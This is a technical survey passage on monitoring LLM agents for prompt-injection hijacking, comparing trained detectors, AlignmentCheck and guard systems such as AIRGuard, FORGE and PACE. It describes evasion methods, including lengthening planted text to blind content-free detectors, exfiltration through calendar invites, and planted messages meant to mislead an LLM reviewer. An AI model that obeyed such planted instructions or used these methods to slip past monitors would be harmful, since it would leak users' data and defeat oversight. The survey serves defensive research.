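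Small datasets support only limited conclusions about rare attacks. If a detector flags none of n harmless sessions, its actual false-positive rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Establishing a rate below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 harmless sessions with no false alarms, roughly five times as many as RAS-Eval contains.

### Rare attacks and harmless look-alikes

Few evaluations of agent detectors report results at low attack rates. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) examined eleven evaluations, including Zavrak's. Attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples, and none of the evaluations varied that share. Abbasi and colleagues then tested their own detectors on *AgentDrift*, which has 831 attacked sessions, 600 ordinary ones and 225 harmless ones that resemble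 attacks.

Three of their detectors are content-blind: they receive tool names, counts and lengths but not the text of arguments or results. The simplest uses ten measures of behaviour, such as the number of calls, the share of calls whose names contain words like "send" or "delete", and the average length of the results. Another adds the number of calls to each tool. The third combines the ten measures with the sequence of tool names.

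They also trained a detector on the frequencies of words and word pairs in the full text, including any planted instructions. And they tested AlignmentCheck, a monitor released by Meta that needs no training. It shows a language model the user's request and the agent's tool calls so far, without their results, and asks whether the latest call pursues a goal the user did not set. In the table, the trained detectors use thresholds that flag 80% of the attacks in their training data, and AlignmentCheck uses its own yes-or-no decision.

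| Detector | AUROC | Attacks caught | Harmless sessions flagged | Precision at a 2% attack rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten behaviour measures | 0.830 | 79.5% | 28.4% | 5.4% |
| Behaviour and tool counts | 0.879 | 77.1% | 19.2% | 7.6% |
| Behaviour and tool order | 0.936 | 68.2% | 4.5% | 23.8% |
| Full text | 0.999 | 76.3% | 0% | at least 77.1% |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 70B | 0.856 | 84.7% | 22.1% | 7.3% |
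| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.817 | 87.4% | 31.3% | 5.4% |

The detector with tool counts has an AUROC of 0.879, but if 2% of sessions contained an attack, it would raise about 12 false alerts for every real one. If one session in a thousand did, 0.4% of its alerts would be real.

The detector's precision depends as much on the choice of harmless sessions as on the attack rate. The same detector flagged 11.8% of ordinary sessions and 38.7% of look-alikes. At a 2% attack rate, its precision would be 11.7% if every harmless session were ordinary and 3.9% if every one were a look-alike. If a deployed agent often did work resembling an attack, such as sending confidential files to outside lawyers, precision would be closer to 3.9%.

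Four of Abbasi and colleagues' results apply logistic regression to different inputs, so they come close to a stage-by-stage comparison. Tool counts alone gave an AUROC of 0.777, the behaviour measures 0.830, the two together 0.879, and the full text 0.999. The near-perfect score for full text depended on how the benchmark's creators generated its sessions, so it may overstate how much a detector needs the text.

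The content-blind detectors had a different weakness. They got much of their signal from the length of tool results, which an attacker can increase by planting longer text. Adding 1,200 characters to the planted text cut the share of attacks caught from 77.1% to 3.3% for the detector that used tool counts, and from 68.2% to zero for the one that used tool order. The researchers did not check whether the longer text would still have hijacked the agent. Even so, a designer who considers storing lengths instead of text should treat them as values the attacker can set.

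### When the agent gains new tools

A detector that uses tool names has nothing to go on when it meets a tool that was not in its training data. Abbasi and colleagues measure this with tool coverage:

tool coverage = test calls whose tool appears in the benign training sessions / all test calls.

Coverage is the share of an agent's calls that use tools from the training sessions, so 480 such calls out of 1,000 give a coverage of 0.48. To find out how performance depends on coverage, the researchers hid a growing share of the tool names in the *AgentDrift* test sessions and left everything else unchanged. The AUROC of the detector that uses behaviour measures stays the same, because those measures don't depend on which tools the training data contained.

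| Tool coverage | Behaviour measures | Behaviour and tool counts |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.830 | 0.879 |
| 78% | 0.830 | 0.853 |
| 48% | 0.830 | 0.825 |
| 23% | 0.830 | 0.800 |
| 0% | 0.830 | 0.787 |

Tool counts improve the detector at full coverage, make no measurable difference at about half coverage, and make it worse below that. The score of the detector that uses tool order fell further, from 0.936 to 0.674. The thresholds also failed. With no known tools, the tool-count detector flagged 65.7% of harmless sessions and the tool-order detector flagged 73.7%.

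Missing information accounts for only part of this decline. The tool-order detector replaces every unknown tool name with the same placeholder, which never appeared in training, so its effect on the score was arbitrary. When the researchers replaced 20% of tool names with the placeholder during training, AUROC at zero coverage rose from 0.674 to 0.794. The share of harmless sessions flagged stayed between 5% and 7% at every level of coverage. The change did not hurt performance at full coverage, so any team that trains a detector on tool names should make it.

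The crossing point near 50% applies to *AgentDrift* and these detectors. In a similar test on recorded runs from AgentDojo, leaving out one group of tasks at a time did not consistently make the tool-count detector worse than the simpler one. But coverage is easy to calculate from any log that keeps tool names, so a team can track it each month and retrain the detector, or at least recheck its threshold, when coverage drops.

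### Moving a detector to another benchmark

Abbasi and colleagues also tested the detectors trained on *AgentDrift* on 2,294 compromised and 392 benign sessions from AgentDojo. To check that AgentDojo's attacks are detectable at all, they trained the same designs on some of AgentDojo's user tasks and tested them on others. The step-embedding detector in the table turns the tool name, arguments and result of each call into a sentence embedding.

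| Detector | AUROC on AgentDojo after training on AgentDrift | AUROC on AgentDojo after training on AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|
| Ten behaviour measures | 0.482 | 0.741 |
| Behaviour and tool counts | 0.473 | 0.797 |
| Behaviour and tool order | 0.513 | 0.840 |
| Step embeddings | 0.481 | 0.956 |
| Full text | 0.520 | 0.996 |

None of the transferred detectors did measurably better than guessing. The one with tool counts flagged 22.5% of compromised sessions and 22.4% of benign ones. The full-text detector flagged nothing at its original threshold.

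Detection from the full text failed to transfer between benchmarks because each benchmark has its own wording. In *AgentDrift*, the text "2026" appears in 74% of benign training sessions and only 5% of attacked ones, a difference unrelated to security. Removing digits or names barely changed the score, because many other words differed in the same way. In AgentDojo, five fixed phrases from the attackers' messages appear in 99.6% of compromised sessions and in no benign session. A rule that searches for those phrases has an AUROC of 0.998. The phrases also appear in 94.7% of sessions where the attack failed, so they indicate that someone tried to hijack the agent, whether or not it obeyed.

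AlignmentCheck, which had no training on either benchmark, did much better on AgentDojo. Its AUROC was 0.930 with Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, and 0.934 with Claude Sonnet 5.5. False alarms would still be a problem. With Llama, it flagged 90.0% of compromised sessions and 17.3% of benign ones, which implies a precision of 9.6% at a 2% attack rate. With Claude, it flagged 88.3% and 3.8%, which implies a precision of 32% at the same attack rate, though the 95% interval runs from 20% to 59%. Some of Claude's false alarms were refusals to answer, which AlignmentCheck counts as alerts by default.

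These figures may be somewhat optimistic because Meta had evaluated the prompt on AgentDojo. But Llama 3.3 dates from 2024, so its 9.6% is weak evidence of what a current model could do. Switching to Claude did not always help. On *AgentDrift*, it raised more false alarms than Llama did, and its precision was only 5.4%.

### How much of the advantage of text is real

Both Zavrak and Abbasi et al. found that text helps a great deal within a benchmark. Some of that advantage is surely real, because changing an argument or falsifying a result can leave the tool's name unchanged. But the transfer results give reason to doubt the size of the gains in both papers, including the 0.251 gain on RAS-Eval.

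Zavrak acknowledges that a text detector could do well partly by recognising how glm-4-flash writes, because that model produced every attacked session, while eight models produced the benign ones. A check confirmed that the short fields don't reveal which model ran a session, but there were too few benign glm-4-flash sessions to test this for text. Separating training and test tasks doesn't solve the problem, because glm-4-flash produced the attacked sessions in both. No detector was trained on RAS-Eval and then tested on ATBench. A version that combined several datasets reached 0.986, but one of them supplied only benign sessions, so a detector could raise its score by learning which dataset each session came from.

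AlignmentCheck's success suggests that seeing the user's request may matter more than seeing the results of calls. It receives the request but never the results, which contain the planted instructions. A transfer the user didn't ask for looks wrong beside the request, whatever words the attacker used. The comparison with the trained detectors doesn't prove that the request made the difference, since AlignmentCheck also uses a far larger model and no benchmark training. Running it on the same sessions with the request hidden would settle the question, but Abbasi and colleagues don't report that test.

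When the tool names were hidden, Llama's AUROC on *AgentDrift* fell from 0.856 to 0.765. This is one of the cleanest measurements available of how much a missing field hurts detection, because the sessions, model and prompt stayed the same and there was no training in which to memorise tasks. The drop shows that tool names help a language model even when it also has the arguments.

The evidence supports teams recording the user's request, tool names and arguments for at least a sample of sessions, and testing detectors on that sample. A text detector's score on a public benchmark is not, on this evidence, a good reason to buy or build it.

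### The effect of merging tools into a few types

Neither paper isolates the effect of replacing many tool names with a few event types, the step that matters most for an action taxonomy. No published study appears to have measured this effect for a trained detector of attacks on agents while keeping the sessions and the detector fixed. Related experiments give only partial answers.

Abbasi and colleagues' behaviour measures use keywords to identify tools that change state. When they tested this coarse label, the keywords found only 44% of the tools that an AI assistant had marked as state-changing. Replacing the keyword labels with the assistant's changed the detector's AUROC by at most 0.024, but this detector relied mainly on the length of results. A detector that relied on event types might be more sensitive to labelling errors.

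*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) compares approval rules by applying several classifications to the same 2,158 recorded agent runs. The paper's own scheme has five classes, from actions with no effect to irreversible ones. Once the agent has read data, the scheme also raises the class of any call that could send data out, unless the destination is on an approved list. The researchers compared it with a simple division into reads and writes, and with a rule that asks for approval only for high-severity actions. The table shows how many attack actions each rule would have held for approval, out of the 29 that the researchers could identify, and how many approval requests it would have made in 1,209 benign runs.

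| Rule | Attack actions held | Approval requests in benign runs |
|---|---|---|
| High severity only | 9 of 29 | 1,087 |
| Reads and writes | 18 of 29 | 1,895 |
| Five classes with session history | 29 of 29 | 1,904 |
| The same, with web visits as ordinary reads | 18 of 29 | 1,891 |

The five classes caught 11 more attack actions than the read/write division, with only nine more requests. The whole gain came from the treatment of web visits. When the researchers treated these as ordinary reads, the five classes did no better than two, as the last row shows. An agent can send data out in the address of a page it requests, so a type that covers both opening a web page and reading a local file hides a possible leak. Which actions shared a type mattered much more than the number of types. The attack sample is small, and it excludes another 18 successful attacks that the researchers could not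 tie to a particular action.

In *A trace abstraction approach for host-based anomaly detection*, Murtaza, Khreich and colleagues (2015) tested merging directly by replacing each system call with the part of the Linux kernel that handles it. They ran the same detectors, STIDE and a hidden Markov model (a statistical model of sequences), on the original and merged traces. On three datasets, the detectors raised about as many false alarms or fewer with the merged traces, and ran much faster.

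An earlier presentation of the idea is less convincing. Hamou-Lhadj (2014), in *Host-Based Anomaly Detection*, merged 338 system calls into eight types and concluded that "Abstraction is not the enemy of accuracy". For the Firefox browser, a new detector using the eight types flagged 0.6% of normal traces, while STIDE flagged at least 44.6% using the original calls. But a hidden Markov model using the original calls flagged only 1.4%, so most of the improvement over STIDE may have come from the choice of detector. All three detectors caught every attack, so the test could not have revealed any detection lost by merging.

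These results apply only partly to agents. Merging helps a detector that has too little data to learn what is normal for each separate call, and a detector monitoring an agent with thousands of rarely used tools has the same problem. But the intrusions in those datasets disturbed the sequence of calls enough to be detectable even after merging. Many attacks on agents keep the usual sequence and change a recipient or a file path, which neither tool names nor event types record.

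A team could run the missing experiment on *AgentDrift* without much work. The team would assign each of the 103 tools to one of four types, then train the same logistic regression separately on counts of tools, counts of types, and counts of four random groups of tools that match the types in size. If the detector does as well with types as with individual tools, merging the tools does it little harm. If it does no better with types than with random groups, the types don't capture anything useful about attacks.

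The team should repeat the test with one area of work, such as banking, left out of the training data. *AgentDrift*'s five areas have no tools in common, so coverage by tool name would drop to zero for the omitted area, while every new tool would still have a familiar type. Event types are most likely to outperform tool names under these conditions, and a test that uses only familiar tools would not show that benefit.

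## Recording effects, data origin and authority

A designer can restore the detail that event types leave out by keeping the text of every call, or by adding a few fields for facts such as what an action will change, where its values came from and who permitted it. Several research systems from 2026 add such fields. The fields separate many overlapping pairs if a person, program or model fills them in correctly before the action runs.

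### Four fields and a record of authority

*AIRGuard* (Qin, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that sits between an agent and its tools and reduces every call to four fields. The capability is the kind of operation, chosen from a fixed list. The target is the object the call acts on, and the expected effect is the change it will make. The influencing resource identifies the content that most directly led the agent to propose the call.

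The table shows these fields for the earlier call that made document 8841 public and for a harmless change to the same document. It assumes the list of capabilities has no separate entry for permissions.

| Field | The user asks for publication | A web page asks for publication | The user asks for a new title |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Write | Write | Write |
| Target | Document 8841 | Document 8841 | Document 8841 |
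| Expected effect | Anyone with the link can read it | Anyone with the link can read it | Its title changes |
| Influencing resource | The user's request | The web page | The user's request |

The expected effect field distinguishes publishing the document from renaming it, and the influencing resource field distinguishes the user's request from the planted instruction. None of the four fields shows who could read the document before the action, so the guard has to look that up first to determine whether the action gives new readers access or repeats an existing setting.

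An action can be permitted even if untrusted content influenced it. If the user asks the agent to publish every document listed on a web page, the page determines the targets, but the user has permitted the action. AIRGuard therefore stores authority separately, in six entries: who granted it, which agent or session received it, which targets it covers, when it expires, which capabilities it allows, and what the guard should do with anything else. Web pages and tool results can't grant authority. A single step can have narrower authority than the whole task, but never wider.

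If a user asks an agent only to change the title of document 8841, the agent's authority might still cover reading and writing that document until the task ends. A call that publishes the document would then pass the authority check, because publishing also counts as a "write" to document 8841. The only remaining safeguard in this example is the guard's risk estimate. For sensitive actions, the guard rates the risk as low, ambiguous or high, based on the task, the expected effect and the session's history. It can then ask the user, inspect a script, run the action in a sandbox or block it. The estimate can make the response stricter, but it can't approve an action outside the agent's authority.

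### What AIRGuard stopped

Qin and colleagues tested the guard on two benchmarks. AgentTrap has 91 attacks, many of them hidden in add-ons and helper scripts, and 50 benign tasks. DTAP-150 has 100 malicious tasks and 50 benign ones in areas such as finance, law and telecoms.

| Benchmark and model | Attacks that succeeded, undefended | With AIRGuard | Benign tasks completed, undefended | With AIRGuard |
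|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentTrap, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9% | 3.3% | 88% | 84% |
| AgentTrap, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.3% | 5.5% | 88% | 84% |
| AgentTrap, GPT-5.4-mini | 13.2% | 8.8% | 94% | 90% |
| AgentTrap, GPT-5.3-codex | 63.7% | 9.9% | 94% | 94% |
| DTAP-150, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18% | 6% | 94% | 76% |
| DTAP-150, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7% | 1% | 90% | 72% |
| DTAP-150, GPT-5.4-mini | 22% | 4% | 86% | 75% |
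| DTAP-150, GPT-5.3-codex | 27% | 3% | 90% | 78% |

The guard had little effect on benign task completion on AgentTrap but lowered it by 11 to 18 percentage points on DTAP-150. With Sonnet, it stopped six more of the 100 attacks, but nine fewer of the 50 benign tasks were completed, which many companies would consider a poor trade-off. Putting the same policy in the model's prompt without enforcing it lowered GPT-5.4-mini's attack rate on DTAP-150 only from 22% to 17%, but did not reduce benign completion.

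These figures don't show how much each field contributed. In several of the published case logs, a broad limit on the agent's capabilities stopped the attack. In one case, the agent had authority only to read, write and respond, so the guard stopped it from running a malicious helper script, but it would have stopped a harmless script too. In another, the guard refused to let the agent read a list of vendors but allowed seven other reads of purchasing documents, and the agent never produced the ranking that the attacker wanted. The refused read may have derailed the attack by chance, so it is poor evidence that the guard had correctly identified the resource influencing the agent.

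When attacks succeeded, the guard had usually misjudged the risk. On AgentTrap, 17 attacks got past it with the two GPT models, and in 11 of them it failed to recognise the decisive action as dangerous.

### Permissions that run out

Authority can also depend on how often an agent has already used it. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) presents a policy language that records how many uses of a permission remain and which earlier call produced each argument. In its main example, an agent must send Alice the public fields of a private report, once. The message body must come from the Sanitize operation, which selects the approved fields, and the address from a particular directory lookup.

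Labeling the body as public would not be enough, because the agent could then send Alice any other public text. The rule about Sanitize stops the agent from sending such text directly, but it covers only the last step, so the agent could still pass an attacker's text through Sanitize and send the result. The designer needs a second rule requiring the input to Sanitize to come from the report.

The monitor deducts a use of the permission before the tool runs, so a failed send counts as a use and the agent can't retry. This prevents a duplicate if the mail server delivered the message but reported an error. If the server did fail, someone has to grant the permission again.

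Permissions that run out are also awkward to maintain. Suppose one permission lets an agent delete object B once, a second lets it delete object A once, and the monitor always uses the first permission that fits. If someone widens the first permission to cover both objects, deleting A uses it up, and the agent can no longer delete B. It can, however, delete A twice. Shivakumar and colleagues built a checker for such changes and tried it on 51 policy revisions they had written for the purpose. It approved all 21 revisions that kept existing workflows working and none of the 30 that broke one. A revision it approves may still be unsafe. For example, raising Alice's limit to two emails breaks no workflow but permits a second email.

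### Following an address into an email

Information about data origin can link an outgoing message to the content that influenced it. Take the earlier example of a vendor's document with a planted instruction, in this case to email internal data to an attacker's address. FORGE, the system by Palumbo and colleagues, would follow the address like this:

1. The file system returns the vendor's document, and FORGE adds this event to a graph with the label "untrusted".
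2. The model reads the conversation so far, including the document, and asks for an internal file. FORGE links the model's message to every earlier message that the model received.
3. The file's contents arrive, and FORGE labels that event "sensitive".
4. The model proposes an email to the attacker's address. The proposal has links to everything in the conversation, so both labels reach it.
5. The monitor waits until the graph includes the whole chain, finds both labels on the email and blocks it.

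The rules are written in Datalog, a logic language in which a definition can refer to itself, so a label can pass through any number of steps. FORGE doesn't need to find the address in the document, and it would block the email even if the model had paraphrased the internal file. But a harmless external email later in the same conversation would also carry both labels.

*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) records the origin of each argument separately. It makes a fixed copy of the proposed call and compares its arguments with values that tools returned earlier. If a tool returned the attacker's address in its own field, PACE matches the recipient argument to that address and links it to the source, and it links the body separately. PACE also looks for protected values in a fixed set of altered forms, including Base64, hexadecimal and common hashes. It doesn't detect a paraphrase, a translation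 or a short fragment, and it may lose the link if the model extracts the address from a paragraph.

PACE therefore has a second check that doesn't depend on finding the source. This check uses the user's authenticated request to determine which effects the agent may cause, with limits on the resource, the arguments, the number of uses and the time. An email to an address outside those limits fails the check wherever the address came from.

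### How much data origin adds

Palumbo and colleagues compared two sets of rules on AgentDojo with a GPT-4o agent. Under one set, the verdict on an action depends on everything in the agent's context, and under the other it depends on whether the user requested the effect and where the action's arguments came from. In every row of their table, the agent gets a reminder of the user's request after each batch of tool results.

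| Defence | Benign tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder only | 83.7% | 14.1% |
| Only the tools a model selects for the task | 73.4% | 3.1% |
| FORGE, rules on the whole context | 33.2% | 0.6% |
| FORGE, rules on effects and arguments | 62.5% | 0.9% |

Labelling the whole context cut the agent's useful work by more than half. Applying rules to individual arguments restored much of that work and gave almost the same protection. The agent completed more tasks with the much simpler tool filter than with either of these defences, so a company that could tolerate 3% of attacks succeeding might prefer the filter. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a newer model would probably obey fewer planted instructions even without a defence.

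Structured rules can also help an agent do its job, because the monitor can report which rule a blocked call broke. In simulated airline customer service, FORGE's rules raised the average success rate of three newer models from 74.7% to 81.5%. In retail, the gain was only about one percentage point.

PACE did well on eight benchmarks with three models. On AgentDojo, it reduced the success rate of the most effective kind of attack from between 48% and 100%, depending on the model, to between 0% and 8.1%. The share of tasks completed fell by at most 2.9 percentage points. Its weakest result in the main comparison was on InjecAgent, another benchmark of planted instructions, where 30.8% of attacks succeeded against gpt-5.6-luna.

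Li and colleagues switched the system's components on and off for 1,167 cases with a Qwen model to find out which part was responsible. The complete system adds a component that adjusts how PACE intervenes in a call. AgentDyn and PASB in the table are two more benchmarks of attacks on agents.

| Active checks | AgentDojo attacks that succeeded | PASB attacks that succeeded | AgentDojo tasks completed | AgentDyn tasks completed |
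|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | 41.4% | 76.8% | 66.7% |
| Data origin | 0% | 31.0% | 13.6% | 0% |
| Authority over effects | 0% | 0% | 64.6% | 36.7% |
| Both | 0% | 0% | 65.2% | 36.7% |
| Complete system | 0% | 0% | 67.2% | 33.3% |

The check on authority over effects provided most of the security. The origin check alone made the agent nearly useless, because agents read untrusted content during most tasks and almost everything they do afterwards traces back to it. On AgentDyn, the origin check flagged 5,842 of 6,647 calls (88%) for intervention. In the tested version of PACE, the authority check can restore a call that the origin check blocked, which keeps the agent useful. But PACE's proof that no recorded path leads from untrusted content to an unsafe effect applies to a stricter version that the experiments didn't test.

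A designer who can record either data origin or authority, but not both, should therefore start with authority. Data origin is most useful in narrow rules, such as one requiring a payee's account number to come from the company's directory.

### Purposes and kinds of data

Some actions are harmful even though their effect is ordinary and their recipient is permitted. A shop can email a customer about a refund, but European data-protection law may forbid sending an advertisement to the same address. *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* addresses such cases with a monitor, C-Trace, which annotates its six kinds of event with data categories and purposes. The table shows four breaches that these annotations expose in the records of a shop's agent.

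| Breach | What the monitor compares |
|---|---|
| The agent sends marketing to a customer who never agreed to it | The call's purpose with earlier consent events |
| It exports a customer's details to an analytics service | The call's purpose with the shop's declared purposes |
| It includes a date of birth and an identity number in a refund lookup | The call's data categories with those the purpose needs |
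| It reads back an address after the customer asked the shop to delete it | The person's identifier with earlier erasure events |

The developer assigns a purpose to each tool in advance, and the monitor adds any other purpose that the user's request mentions. A pattern-matching program finds the data categories in messages and arguments. Consent events come only from the application's opt-in system, so a customer's claim in the chat to have consented yesterday doesn't create one.

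The experiment used four agents, each facing 400 attack dialogues. With exact data categories, C-Trace stopped every violation and raised no false alarms in 100 harmless dialogues per agent. Microsoft's Presidio, a program that recognises personal data but keeps no history, let through 98% of the attempts to make the shop's agent bypass consent. An email address looks the same in a refund notice and an advertisement, so recognising it isn't enough to detect a consent violation.

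The study simulated annotation errors rather than measuring how accurately a deployed monitor would annotate real conversations, so the perfect score is little evidence of accuracy in deployment. When the monitor randomly lost 10% of data categories, it missed up to 12% of violations of a given kind, and when it lost half, it missed up to 60%. Adding wrong categories at a rate of 10% caused false alarms in up to 16% of harmless dialogues.

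The simulation did not alter purposes, although they can be wrong too. The shop assigns its customer-notification tool to "support". If the agent used this tool to send an advertisement and the request didn't mention marketing, the call's purpose would still be "support", the same as for a delivery notice. Telling the two apart would require checking the message itself or using separate tools with separate permissions.

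### Reversibility, reach and access

Monitors can also record how much damage an action could do, which helps reviewers decide which alerts to open first. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* bases an action's severity level on whether someone can undo it, whether it reaches other people or shared data, and whether it grants lasting access.

| Level | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | No harm, or only the user's own task |
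| 1 | A control blocked the harmful attempt |
| 2 | A reversible harm to the current user |
| 3 | An irreversible harm to the current user |
| 4 | The harm reaches another person, an outside address or shared data |
| 5 | Someone gains access or other privileges |
| 6 | Two or more completed harmful actions grow in severity |

A table lists the properties of each tool in the test that can change something. Where an action's reach depends on the recipient, the severity program also uses the call's arguments. In one experiment, a defence removed the email tool, and the attack success rate fell from 40% to zero according to AgentDojo's own check, which tested only for an email. The severity program searched for the attacker's address in any action that changed something, and it found one successful attack among the 55 defended runs. The agent had invited the attacker's address to a calendar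 event and put the message in the event.

A live monitor should store the three properties separately, because the order of the levels is debatable. Sharing a lunch menu with an attacker gets level 5, but deleting the only copy of a company's accounts gets only level 3. Every read gets level 0, so opening a salary file counts as harmless until the agent sends it somewhere. Reversibility also depends on the system. Adding text to a file is irreversible on the test's cloud drive, which keeps no old versions, but easy to undo on a drive that keeps them.

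### Letting a model read the whole record

All of these fields require someone to decide in advance which facts matter. The alternative is to keep the full record of prompts, calls and results and ask a language model whether anything looks wrong. OpenAI reports reviewing its internal coding agents this way. A model with the whole record can detect a harm that nobody had listed, and it can read the script that a general-purpose tool ran. A team can also review old records again with a better model or a new question, but any review can cover only what was captured.

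The cost depends mainly on how often the model reads the record. Suppose an average session has 40 calls and produces 50,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), and the reviewing model costs $1 per million tokens. Reading each finished session once costs five cents, or $5,000 a day for 100,000 sessions. Reading the record before every call, when it averages half its final length, costs about a dollar per session, or $100,000 a day. Reusing earlier computation would lower the second figure, but it would probably still be much higher than the first.

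Rules on fields are also far faster than a language model reading full records. With 32 agents running at once, FORGE's median decision took 0.72 milliseconds, including the trip between the agent and the monitor. C-Trace's rules took about two microseconds per event. A language model may need several seconds to read a long record, which is acceptable before a bank transfer but not before each of several hundred file reads. A team that reviews full records will therefore usually do so after the session, too late to prevent the action.

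Full records are worse for privacy because they include every document and message that the agent handled. Fields reveal less, but a file path or recipient can still be sensitive. C-Trace also has to read a message to find its data categories, although the monitor can discard the message afterwards.

Models are less consistent than rules, but good enough for many purposes. In the severity study, three models graded 188 runs from lists of tool calls and matched the program's level in 86% to 97% of cases. All three gave level 4 to each of the three runs that the program had put at level 6. The study treats this as a blind spot for escalating attacks, but level 4 may have been a reasonable grade, since in the study's own example of escalation the agent sends data outside (level 4) and then deletes the sent message (level 3).

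In the C-Trace study, a model read transcripts of 251 violations with the text of the law as its guide. It agreed with the study's fixed test on 88% of them, ranging from 71% for consent to 100% for erasure, and flagged 4% of harmless transcripts. The model was GPT-4o mini, so a current one might do better. But the study attributes the disagreement over consent to a real ambiguity about when a support channel used for another purpose needs fresh consent. C-Trace's rules gave identical verdicts in different policy languages on every trace in the comparison. That consistency is valuable in an audit, but it doesn't show that the rules resolve the ambiguity correctly.

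The last difference is that a model that reads the whole record also reads the attacker's instructions, which may include a message for the reviewer, such as a false statement that the security team approved the transfer. A rule that compares the recipient with an approved list isn't affected by such text. The models in the severity study received only tool names, short summaries of arguments and whether each call succeeded, so their high agreement doesn't show how they would perform when tool results contain planted text. AIRGuard's restriction on its risk estimate is a sensible precaution here too. The reviewing model may raise an alarm or request approval, but it may not approve an action that the rules forbid.

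### Where the fields go wrong

Fields that a model infers are also exposed to hostile text. AIRGuard's "influencing resource" field is particularly hard to fill in correctly, because an agent may have read 20 documents before a call, and the call doesn't show which one influenced it. If a web page causes the guard to record that an instruction came from the user, the field makes the attack look legitimate. Errors also add up across fields. If a model fills in four fields, each with an independent 95% chance of being correct, only about 81% of records will be entirely correct. A record should therefore show whether each value came from the call, a declaration or a model, so that a rule for payments can ignore values a model inferred.

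Fixed lists still group different actions under one value, such as AIRGuard's "write" or C-Trace's "support". Adding more values helps, but not with a general-purpose tool such as a shell, because an adapter (the code that translates a tool's calls into the common fields) can't declare one expected effect for it. PACE refuses any call whose operation or arguments it has no definition for. This is safe, but someone has to write a definition before the agent can use a new tool.

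Every system here also relies on its adapters. FORGE doesn't record network connections that bypass the code it has instrumented. PACE can't detect when a tool reads an extra file or contacts another service during a permitted call. A second program checks PACE's decisions, but it uses the same definitions, so both miss whatever the definitions omit. Agenra's core is mathematically verified, but the proof doesn't cover the Python code that translates calls for it. If that code supplies the wrong recipient, the core will apply its rules correctly but to the wrong email.

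A designer can measure some of these errors by comparing predictions with outcomes. AIRGuard's log can record both the expected effect and the one the guard observed. If the expected effect was a new title and the document service reports a new audience, the adapter or the model was wrong. Running this comparison on every call to a few important services gives a continuing error rate for the field. The comparison can't cover effects the monitor can't observe, such as what a recipient does with an email.

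The table lists the fields with a pair of actions that each can separate.

| Field | Actions it separates | What fills it in | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Sharing a lunch menu and sharing a salary file | The adapter, from the arguments | Services name the same object differently |
| Expected effect | Renaming a document and publishing it | Tool definitions, or a model for scripts | A definition for every tool and option |
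| Influencing resource | A call the user prompted and one a web page prompted | The guard's inference | Hard to verify, and an error can excuse an attack |
| Authority and its expiry | A requested email and an unrequested one | A program that reads the user's request or company policy | Misread requests and blocked legitimate work |
| Remaining uses | One permitted payment and a repeat of it | A counter in the monitor | Retries after failures, and policy changes that break workflows |
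| Origin of each argument | Paying an account from the directory and one from an email | Comparison with earlier tool results | Misses paraphrases and text the model rewrites |
| Links between events | An email before the agent read an untrusted page and one after | Hooks around model and tool calls | Implicates most later actions |
| Data category | A refund lookup by order number and one with an identity number | A program that scans the content | Access to private text, and extraction errors |
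| Purpose | A delivery notice and an advertisement | The developer, for each tool | Wrong when one tool serves several purposes |
| Consent and erasure | Marketing before and after a customer agrees | The application's own records | A connection to those records |
| Reversibility | Deleting a file with a backup and one without | A table for each system | Review whenever backups or tools change |
| Reach and lasting access | A private draft and a file shared with an outsider | Arguments and an account directory | A lookup for each recipient |
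| Full text | Harms that no other field describes | The agent program | Storage, privacy, and a model to read it |
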